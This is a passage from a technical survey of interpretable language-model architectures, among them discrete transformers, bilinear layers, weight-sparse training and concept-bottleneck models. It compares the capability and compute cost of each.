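Transformer Programs mostly work with categories, so arithmetic turns into long tables. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed the Discrete Transformer to produce formulas instead. It works as follows:

1. Each position holds a list of ordinary numbers, beginning with the input. Every component adds one number to the list and never overwrites an old one.
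2. Each component chooses which numbers to read. Annealing hardens this choice as the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, with the same move from softmax to sparsemax as in the adaptive version.
3. An attention head acts as a pointer. It selects one position and copies a number from it unchanged.
4. Small networks do the arithmetic, each with two numbers as input and one as output.
5. The final answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

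To extract rules, a program checks whether each attention head always attends a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits each arithmetic unit's recorded inputs and outputs. The method then works backward from the answer, substituting these rules until only the original inputs remain.

One task is to compute the parity of the last two bits. With x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the extracted program contains

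```
v = 3.57 * (y - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * y
```

Two heads had both fetched y, and their weights of 0.10 and 0.07 appear here as one term. Multiplying out the first line gives

v ≈ 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01

and putting this into the second line gives

output ≈ 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01

Apart from rounding, this is x + y − 2xy. The formula gives 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ, so it computes their parity exactly.

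Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The extracted programs scored a perfect 1.00 on 20 of them, and the other four scores were:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Binary addition | 0.99 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 |
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | 0.67 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 |

MIPS, which extracts Python from recurrent networks, had solved 21 of the 24 tasks, including binary addition. The Discrete Transformer also recovered accurate formulas for five tasks that MIPS can't handle, which involve continuous values such as the height of a falling object.

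The four imperfect scores reflect what the networks failed to learn rather than errors in translating them into programs. On division by 3, for example, the network's average squared error in training was 0.22. Its square root, 0.47, matches the typical error of the extracted program. The errors also match on the other three tasks. The overall success rate also depends on the choice of tasks, because Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express.

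Some of the extracted rules also work for only one input length. Every input had ten numbers, followed by the running answers. The program for a running total adds the previous answer to the number nine places before it, which is the next number to add only if the input has exactly ten numbers. With 20 numbers, the correct distance would be 19.

Zhang and colleagues state that their design trades expressivity, the range of functions it can represent, for interpretability. An ordinary attention head can average a thousand positions in one step, while a Discrete Transformer head fetches one number and an arithmetic unit combines two. A network that computes parity by merging pairs of bits needs three rounds for eight bits and ten for 1,024. A task whose steps each depend on the previous one may need a layer for every step. The number of layers may therefore have to grow with the length of the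 input. The running-total program avoids this by writing out each intermediate answer and reading it back.

Allowing more inputs per unit helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A small network failed on the parity of three bits with two-input units but succeeded with three-input units. With four inputs per unit, the formulas for addition modulo 3 became about ten times less accurate, because there were more possible formulas to search.

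Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer's results only with the published figures for MIPS. They did not train an ordinary transformer on the same tasks, so any loss of capability remains unmeasured.

### Discrete codes inside language models

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, measured how a discrete bottleneck affects next-token prediction. They added codebooks, which are lists of learned vectors called codes, to the layers of pretrained transformers. Each codebook compares the layer's activations with all its codes, selects the k most similar and outputs their sum. They then trained the codes and the rest of the model together. Code selection is all-or-nothing from the start of this training, without annealing, and only the selected codes are updated.

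The first test of the method used sequences from a finite-state machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. Single codes came to represent single states, although each layer had only 128 neurons. A code identified its state with an average precision of 97%, compared with 71% for the best single neuron.

The most readable version of the model lost the most capability. The ordinary transformer followed the machine's rules on 96.8% of transitions. The version that Tamkin and colleagues analyzed, with a single active code at every attention head and MLP layer, followed them on 63.7%. Its next-token accuracy was only slightly lower than the ordinary transformer's, at 45.3% compared with 46.4%, because the machine's random choices limit how well any model can predict. Raising k to 128 brought rule-following back to 95.8%, but each activation was then a sum of 128 codes.

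On Wikipedia text, they tested a model with 410 million parameters:

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410 million, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410 million, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410 million, 100 codes per MLP layer | 3.03 | 42.5% |

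Tamkin and colleagues added codes to a model that had already been trained. With eight codes per head, it did about as well as an ordinary model with 39% as many parameters. This figure is not a compute multiplier, because they did not train both designs from scratch at several budgets. Performance fell less in a much smaller model trained on children's stories, which had a loss of 1.66 with codes and 1.57 without.

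The codebooks reduced capability, yet they made the model only partly readable. The eight-code model has no codebooks on its MLP layers, and its residual stream still holds continuous vectors. Researchers can label codes and switch them on to steer the text toward a topic, but they cannot convert the model into a program.

### When discreteness improves generalization

A discrete bottleneck can also make a network more capable. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) trained networks to run textbook algorithms on graphs, such as finding the shortest path between points. At every step, each point and each connection must be in one of a fixed set of states. Hard attention lets each point receive one message at a time. Quantities such as distances stay outside the states, and the network can only compare, move, add or increment them.

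The training graphs had at most 16 points and the test graphs up to 1,600. On shortest paths, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared their design with the Pointer Graph Network, an existing continuous design:

| Points in graph | Pointer Graph Network, points right | Pointer Graph Network, whole graphs right | Discrete network, whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 100% |
| 160 | 92.0% | 0% | 100% |
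| 1,600 | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |

The discrete network was also perfect on the other five algorithms at every size. Without the discrete states, the same design did no better than the baselines, probably because exact states keep small errors from building up, as in the automata that outperformed the recurrent networks they came from. Hard attention also helps, because its weights do not become diluted as the graph grows.

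Stronger continuous designs came closer on graphs of 64 points. One reached 99.1% on shortest paths, and another matched the discrete network's 100% on depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before trying the next.

Because the set of states is finite, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also check every possible state transition in their trained networks, and they confirmed that each one matched the original algorithm. The networks therefore give correct answers on graphs of any size, which testing a sample of cases could not establish.

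These results depend on step-by-step supervision, in which the training data includes the algorithm's intermediate states. Someone therefore had to know the algorithm already, as with the parity program that a transformer was taught in the ALTA paper. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained networks without this supervision on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point. None reached a perfect score. The best networks used their own discrete states to record how far each point was from the start, and they failed at distances greater than the number of states.

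## Language models with bilinear layers or sparse weights

Some researchers change one feature of an ordinary language model, such as its activation function or the number of its nonzero weights, and then train it on text as usual. They can compare its loss directly with the unmodified model's. This comparison is better evidence of how much the change reduces capability than accuracy on small algorithmic tasks is.

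### Replacing the activation function with a product

An ordinary MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The activation function makes the weights hard to read because whether a neuron is on depends on the whole input. The two matrices alone therefore don't show how a given input feature affects a given output.

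A bilinear layer has two input matrices and no activation function. It computes W₁x and W₂x, multiplies their matching entries, and passes the products to the output matrix. Written out for hidden unit a, the product is

h_a = (Σ_i W1_ai x_i) · (Σ_j W2_aj x_j) = Σ_i Σ_j (W1_ai W2_aj) x_i x_j

For each hidden unit a and pair of inputs i and j, a bilinear layer has one fixed number, W1_ai W2_aj. These numbers form a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. Second-order recurrent networks use a similar tensor to multiply the state by the input, whereas a bilinear layer multiplies the input by itself.

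Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to analyze a layer without running it on any text. They choose an output direction of interest, such as the direction that promotes a certain word. The tensor then reduces to a matrix Q, and the layer's output in that direction is xᵀQx. Because x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, Q can be made symmetric without changing the output, and any symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions v, its eigenvectors, each with a strength λ:

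xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Suppose that a layer has two inputs, n for "there is a negation" and b for "the text is heading toward a negative word", and that its output should be high only when both are present. The product n·b does this. Its matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere, and its eigenvectors point along n + b and n − b, with strengths 1/2 and −1/2. The sum becomes

(n + b)²/4 − (n − b)²/4 = n·b

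If only one input is on, the two terms are equal and cancel. If both are on, the second term is zero and the output is 1.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this form in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. After a word such as "not", it switches the model's prediction from negative words such as "bad" to positive ones such as "good". Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation. They chose this example because it was clear, but also report that two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most of the output features they tested, counting only text where the feature was active.

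The method can also recover a hidden rule. In a public challenge, researchers had to work out how a network labeled images of handwritten digits. The network compared each image with a target, a particular picture of a 1, and with the target's negative. Earlier solvers needed the data set and several insights. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its main eigenvector was a picture of the target. But the method does not work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

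These components are interpretable, but they are not yet rules. An eigenvector is a direction with a strength, and a person still has to name it and decide when its contribution is large enough to matter. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues also need sparse autoencoders to find meaningful output directions, so their analysis again depends on a data set. The decomposition covers one layer at a time. Two consecutive bilinear layers already involve products of four inputs, and a real transformer has attention between them.

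### What the product costs

The baseline for bilinear layers is SwiGLU, which also multiplies two projections of the input but first passes one of them through the smooth activation function Swish. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these layers in a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing pieces of web text. Layers with two input matrices have more weights, so he gave them a third fewer hidden units to keep parameters and compute equal. Pearce and colleagues later trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on children's stories. Losses in the table are comparable only within a column:

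| Layer | Shazeer, equal parameters and compute | Pearce and colleagues, equal data | Pearce and colleagues, equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | | |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU (ReLU on one factor) | 1.645 | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.321 | 1.336 |

The bilinear layer therefore performs better than the older ReLU design and slightly worse than SwiGLU. In the second experiment, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training, a compute multiplier of about 1.06. The tie at equal training time is weaker evidence because it arises from the extra time the activation function takes in this software, and Pearce and colleagues note that a better implementation might change it. They found similar results at the other sizes they tested, but neither study made the comparison at the scale of current models.

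Fine-tuning can also make an existing model bilinear. The Swish function in a SwiGLU layer becomes linear when its parameter β is zero, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

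To close the remaining gap, Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, put a mild activation function back on one of the two factors. It is nearly linear for small values and flattens out for large ones:

f(x) = (x − 0.01 · sign(x)) / (1 + 0.5 · |x|)

On digit images, the leading eigenvectors of the resulting layer closely matched those of a bilinear layer, and the most important had a cosine similarity above 0.95. But the resulting layer no longer computes an exact product, so the eigenvectors describe it only approximately.

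The evidence that the new function improves performance on text is weak. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, it reached a loss of 1.9020, compared with 1.9021 for ReGLU, 1.9042 for SwiGLU and 1.9065 for the bilinear layer. These losses differ by less than 0.005, and Abohwo and Mosen report repeated runs only for their image experiments, so the order could be due to chance. The bilinear layer did almost as well as the others in these small models, so there was little lost performance for the new function to recover.

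### Softmax linear units

An earlier attempt to design a more readable MLP layer shows how a loss of capability can disappear for the wrong reason. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each neuron to respond to a single concept. Their activation function makes the neurons in a layer compete by multiplying each value by its share of a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

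The function turns four neurons' values of 4, 1, 4 and 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. It leaves a feature that has its own neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a feature spread evenly over many neurons.

On its own, this function made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Adding an extra layer normalization after the function removed the loss. Models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, although Elhage and colleagues had not tuned them.

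"Softmax Linear Units" argues that adding normalization after its new activation function helped performance partly by letting superposition back in. In superposition, features are spread over many neurons. Normalization rescales each layer's activations to a standard size, so when the activation function shrinks a spread-out feature, normalization can enlarge it again and later layers can still use it. The largest activations therefore look easy to interpret, while the small ones carry other features.

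In a blind test, human evaluators found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in the modified models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. In the largest model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The test used only text on which a neuron was strongly active, so it could not detect features hidden in weak activations, and Elhage and colleagues later warned against using the test to guide architecture design. Their models lost little capability, but a network without superposition might lose more.

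### Removing layer normalization

Layer normalization also makes ordinary transformers harder to analyze. It divides a vector by the standard deviation of all its entries, so the effect of one component depends on all the others. This division prevented the decompilation of the transformer that recognized strings without three 0s in a row.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalization in trained GPT-2 models of all four sizes with a fixed linear operation, then trained the models a little more so the other weights could adjust. The loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, rose by about 0.03. Researchers can now measure a component's direct contribution to a prediction exactly, whereas before they had to treat the normalization's standard deviation as constant. This removes an obstacle to rule extraction but doesn't produce any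 rules, because the MLP and attention layers are as complex as before.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made a much more drastic change by training weight-sparse transformers. Each neuron has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

Their models have a GPT-2-style design, typically with eight layers and a width of 2,048, and were trained on Python code generated by OpenAI's models. Each model starts dense. Training repeatedly sets the smallest weights to zero, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of the run, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough.

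A milder constraint allows only about one in four activations to be nonzero. The model also has one dense table of which tokens tend to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to measure how readable a model is. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must continue a variable with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds a string. In another, it must tell from a file's name whether the program will read or write the file.

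They then prune the model separately for each task. Each node, meaning a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, gets a switch that freezes it at its average activation when turned off. Training turns off as many switches as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measure readability by the number of edges, or nonzero weights, among the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks.

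### The circuit that closes a string

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. According to OpenAI, the model first represents the two kinds of quote in separate channels of the residual stream, and two neurons then combine these into an "any quote" signal and a "which quote" signal. An attention head uses the "any quote" signal to find the opening quote and copies the "which quote" signal from there. The head's query is always the same, so its attention depends only on the "any quote" signal.

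Suppose the model has to predict whether `")` or `')` comes after `print("hello`. The opening bracket and quote form a single token. A positive copy of the "which quote" signal raises the probability of `")`, and a negative copy raises the probability of `')`.

In simplified form, the signals for this example are:

| Token | "Any quote" signal | "Which quote" signal | Attention from the last position |
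|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | About 0 | About 0 | Low |
| `("` | Positive | Positive | High |
| `hello` | About 0 | About 0 | Low |

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could trace such a circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task in advance.

Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing nested lists is less tidy, but it led to a correct prediction. The model has to choose between `]` and `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. They predicted that the full model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did.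 Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

The channels in this second circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. Interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, even though Gao and colleagues chose the tasks that looked simplest.

### Why larger models improve the trade-off

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with equal loss on ordinary code. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes the circuits smaller but increases the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both.

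For example, a dense matrix connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has a million weights, 1,000 per neuron. A sparse matrix with about 32,000 inputs and 32,000 neurons could have the same number of nonzero weights, with only one entry in 1,000 nonzero and about 32 connections per neuron. The wider network can represent everything the narrow one can, because it can leave the extra neurons unused. It also has room to give more features their own neurons, as the capacity argument about superposition suggests.

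Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. In complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Where the cost comes from

Gao and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much compute applies to both training and use. They give a single range for all causes, though their discussion allows a rough separation of them. They don't show how the multiplier changes with scale, so it is unclear whether it grows or shrinks in larger models.

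Much of the computation is multiplication by zero. In the example above, the wide matrix has as many nonzero weights as the narrow one, but a graphics processor that treats it as dense does 1,000 times as much arithmetic. Skipping the zeros is difficult because these chips are fastest when they load and multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose units are faster when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero, so running a finished sparse model could take considerably less computing time.

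Training is harder to speed up. Each step involves three large matrix products, which compute the outputs, pass the error signal back through the layers, and calculate how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights, so software could skip most of their arithmetic. The third multiplies two dense matrices. In a dense implementation the three take about the same amount of arithmetic, so eliminating the first two entirely would cut the total by only about two-thirds. A larger reduction would require estimating which weights to update without calculating all the updates.

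Better optimization could save more compute. Many neurons permanently stop activating during training, which wastes compute, and Gao and colleagues doubt that their method searches efficiently for the best set of weights to keep. Starting training with dense weights improves the final model, but even a perfect sparse implementation would then save little early in training.

Nobody has measured how much capability the constraint itself would remove with ideal hardware and optimization. In a model of fixed size, zeroing more weights makes the loss worse, so the effect looks large relative to the total number of weights. But when Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, and therefore sparser, the loss improved. This suggests that sparsity hurts more by using hardware inefficiently than by making each nonzero weight less useful.

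Better engineering could remove only part of the hardware inefficiency. A chip built for sparse networks would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, and this wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks of this kind cannot match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely ever to reach the frontier of capability. They aim for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

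### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models might help to explain the best dense models even if they cannot replace them. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one and placed a translator between the two, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP layer.

Training rewards accurate translation between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also uses hybrid models, which start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Hybrids are penalized when their predictions differ from the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to compute similar things to the dense model at the same layer, because otherwise the second part of a hybrid could not use the output of the first.

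Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by editing a readable signal in the sparse model and sending the change across to the dense model. In one test, the text contained a double quote, and they changed the "which quote" channel to its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon. The dense model responded in the right direction but less strongly.

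This approach requires training a second, inefficient network. Two successful edits in a four-layer model are encouraging but don't show that the sparse model accounts for most of the dense model's behavior. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important behaviors, such as deception.

### Attempts to lower the cost

By November 2026, weight-sparse training still needed far more compute than ordinary training, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) came with code that trains sparse models about three times faster than OpenAI's code. Drori also combined a sparse core with a dense output layer, which loses less capability than making the whole model sparse, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

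Other researchers leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only the eight most active affect the output. To test readability, they had a language model describe each neuron and use the description to predict where the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The circuits they found for individual predictions had a median of 12 neurons.

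Korznikov and colleagues argue that a modest increase in width can compensate for strong sparsity. By their formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only 2.3 times as wide. But that compares two sparse models. Their main model is eight times as wide as the dense model that matched its loss, which had 1,024 neurons per layer. Based on the multiplications in each layer, the sparse model does roughly six times as much arithmetic per token, or three times as much if the software skips the inactive neurons' outputs. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the compute multiplier is probably about that size. This is far below 100, but the method makes the neurons readable while leaving the weights that connect them dense.

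A related design may not reduce capability. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaced each MLP layer with a very large pool of neurons that have no activation function. For every token, a small network selects eight neurons from each pool and sets how strongly each one contributes. With those choices fixed, the layer is a linear map. At four compute budgets, these models had lower perplexity than ordinary models trained with the same compute, because a large pool adds parameters without adding much arithmetic. Putting activation functions back made perplexity worse, raising it from 18.2 to at least 20.6 at the largest budget.

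The evidence that Schug's layers are readable is much weaker than the evidence that they perform well. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, the layer selected similar neurons for similar words, so "dog" shared neurons with words for other animals. For some words, such as "wore", the closest matches had no apparent connection. Grouping words like this falls well short of a circuit like the one that closes a string.

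It is also possible to simplify a model that has already finished training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a gate to every attention link between two positions in the text. Further training closed as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen limit:

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention links still open |
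|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Draye and colleagues say this keeps the original performance, but their limits allowed the loss to rise by 0.02 and 0.05. A rise of 0.05 is small but not negligible, since it is about four times the gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU in Shazeer's experiment. The method also simplifies only how information moves between positions, leaving the MLP layers as dense as before.

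*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead takes a dense weight matrix from a trained model and rewrites it as the product of two sparse matrices. The coordinates between the two become circuit units that researchers can switch off one at a time. Its code covers all 48 matrices in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, and single matrices in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. This method avoids training a sparse language model from scratch, so its main drawbacks are the work of decomposing the matrices and any error in reproducing the originals.

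## Language models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck fixes the meanings of its parts before training, whereas people have to work out what the parts of a sparse or bilinear layer mean afterward. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020. The network first scores a list of concepts that people have named, and a second stage computes the answer from those scores alone. For example, a network might score a knee X-ray for "narrowed joint space" and "bone spurs", then grade it from a weighted sum of those scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can change it and see how the grade changes. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

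The design loses accuracy if the answer depends on something missing from the list of named concepts. This is a serious problem for language models, because two texts that share the concepts "investing" and "risk" can continue with quite different words. In 2024 Aya Ismail and colleagues added a second channel to bottlenecks in generative models, made up of unnamed concepts that the network learns on its own. Training penalizes overlap between these and the named concepts. The channel restores the missing information, but someone still has to work out what its concepts mean.

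Guide Labs, a company that raised $9.3 million to bring interpretable models to market, has scaled up this approach. In June 2026 it published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which describes an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, and a scaling study of smaller models. The company concludes that interpretability raises loss by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Guide Labs released code for running the model but not for training it, so outsiders can't easily repeat the scaling study.

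### An exact sum over concepts

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, most of them topics such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. Guide Labs had a language model tag passages of text, merged similar tags to form the list, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages. In a blind test, people rated how well the names fitted lists of typical words. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

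The labels apply to whole passages, so training only asks that a concept be active somewhere in the passage. If the model gives a concept probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on at successive tokens, the probability that it appears at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.75, which training compares with the label.

An ordinary transformer ends with a vector h at each position. To score a possible next token y, it multiplies h by that token's output weights, W_y. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

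h = k + u + r

Here k is a sum of vectors for named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The vector u is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, and r is the residual, meaning whatever is left. Because the output step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose the model is answering a question about putting all one's savings into one stock, and its next word may be "risk". With invented numbers, the sum could be:

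| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Investing and Capital Markets | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | 3.9 |
| Residual | | | 1.3 |
| Score for "risk" | | | 10.0 |

Setting "Risk and Danger" to zero while holding the other parts fixed would lower the score by exactly 3.6.

The residual r is defined by subtraction, so the three parts always add up to the original h. A finished concept model therefore makes the same predictions as an ordinary transformer with the same weights, and the module does not restrict what the model can compute. The module affects capability only through its extra arithmetic and through training, which randomly drops the residual and adds penalties that push information into the concepts.

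A strict bottleneck reduces capability much more. When Guide Labs trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, its loss stayed well above that of the same model with the residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, leveled off at about 31% instead of 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. The unnamed concepts alone did not recover the lost performance, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

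This result seems to conflict with the company's earlier reports. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a module with no residual and reports that models with and without the module had almost overlapping accuracy curves. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The second finding is compatible with the strict version's failure, since a model can rely on the residual while it learns and much less afterwards. Some damage may also raise the loss without lowering multiple-choice accuracy.

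Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction passes through the concepts and reports a share of 87.6% for Steerling-8B. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts alone could be much smaller. The formula also adds the absolute values of the three terms (named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual). If the named concepts contributed +5 to a score, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +2, the concepts' share would be 83%, even though they cancel and the whole score comes from the residual.

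### Four families of models

The scaling study compares two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept module. Autoregressive models predict the next token, as most language models do. Diffusion models, such as Steerling-8B, learn to fill in masked tokens and can produce several at once.

Guide Labs trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. It fitted a curve through the losses at each budget to find the best size, then fitted a power law to the best loss from each budget. All the models used the same web text, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and the budgets include the concept module's computation. This is a much fairer comparison than most readable designs have had. Its main weakness is that every model used the same peak learning rate, rather than one tuned for each design.

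The fitted results were:

| Family | Exponent of loss against compute | Fitted lower limit on loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

The losses of the concept models fall faster than those of the ordinary models, and the 90% intervals on the exponents do not overlap in either pair. This is inconsistent with a fixed offset, which would require the exponents within each pair to match. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

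Guide Labs gives a more likely explanation, which is that the fixed concept library handicaps the smallest models. The library has the same number of concepts at every scale, so it dominates a tiny network and hardly matters in a large one. The company's formula for training compute gives the following overheads:

| Transformer parameters | Concept module's share of all parameters | Extra compute per token |
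|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 191% |
| 198 million | 38% | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| About 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

At a given budget, a small concept model uses much of its compute on the library and trains its transformer less. This inflates its loss, so the fitted curve starts high and falls steeply. Part of the gap at small scale comes from this effect and should disappear in larger models, which supports the company's case. But the same effect makes the fitted exponents unreliable for predicting the gap at larger scales.

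The fitted limits are even less reliable. For autoregressive models, adding concepts appears to lower the best achievable loss by 0.66. Concept labels might help training a little, but an improvement this large is implausible because an ordinary transformer could make the same predictions with the same weights. The interval on the limit is also 0.7 to 1.1 wide for three of the four families, far wider than any gap the study would need to detect. For diffusion models, the limit also depends on how the loss is estimated. Four methods applied to the same ordinary models gave limits from 1.9 to 3.4.

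The company's listed compute budgets run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 52 rather than the three orders of magnitude it refers to. The budgets for ordinary and concept models overlap only between 10^19 and about 10^20. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22, roughly 700 times the top of that overlap. The study has no ordinary model of that size trained on the same data, so a constant gap up to 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

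### The offset as a compute multiplier

Guide Labs plots the best loss at each budget without tabulating the values, so the compute multiplier can only be estimated as a range. The exponents of the ordinary models convert a gap in loss at equal compute into a multiplier. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.060), a model whose loss is 5% too high has wasted a factor of

1.05^(1/0.060) ≈ 2.3

in compute. Other gaps convert as follows:

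| Loss above the ordinary model's | Multiplier, autoregressive | Multiplier, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 6.0 |

A loss gap of 3% to 10% could still look modest on a plot of loss against compute, so a compute multiplier between about 1.6 and 6 is a reasonable guess for the small models. At 8 billion parameters, the extra arithmetic would make the multiplier about 1.03 if the training penalties did no harm. Even a multiplier of 6 is far below the 100 to 1,000 that OpenAI estimated for sparse weights.

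A fixed offset in loss also need not mean a fixed compute multiplier. Loss curves flatten as they approach their limit, so each further improvement takes more compute. Suppose the distance to the limit halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, and the concept model's loss is always 0.1 higher than the ordinary model's. When the concept model is 0.8 above the limit and the ordinary one is 0.7 above it, the concept model needs about 2.4 times as much compute to catch up. When they are 0.3 and 0.2 above it, the concept model needs about 15 times as much. A small constant gap could therefore take far more compute to close for models near the frontier.

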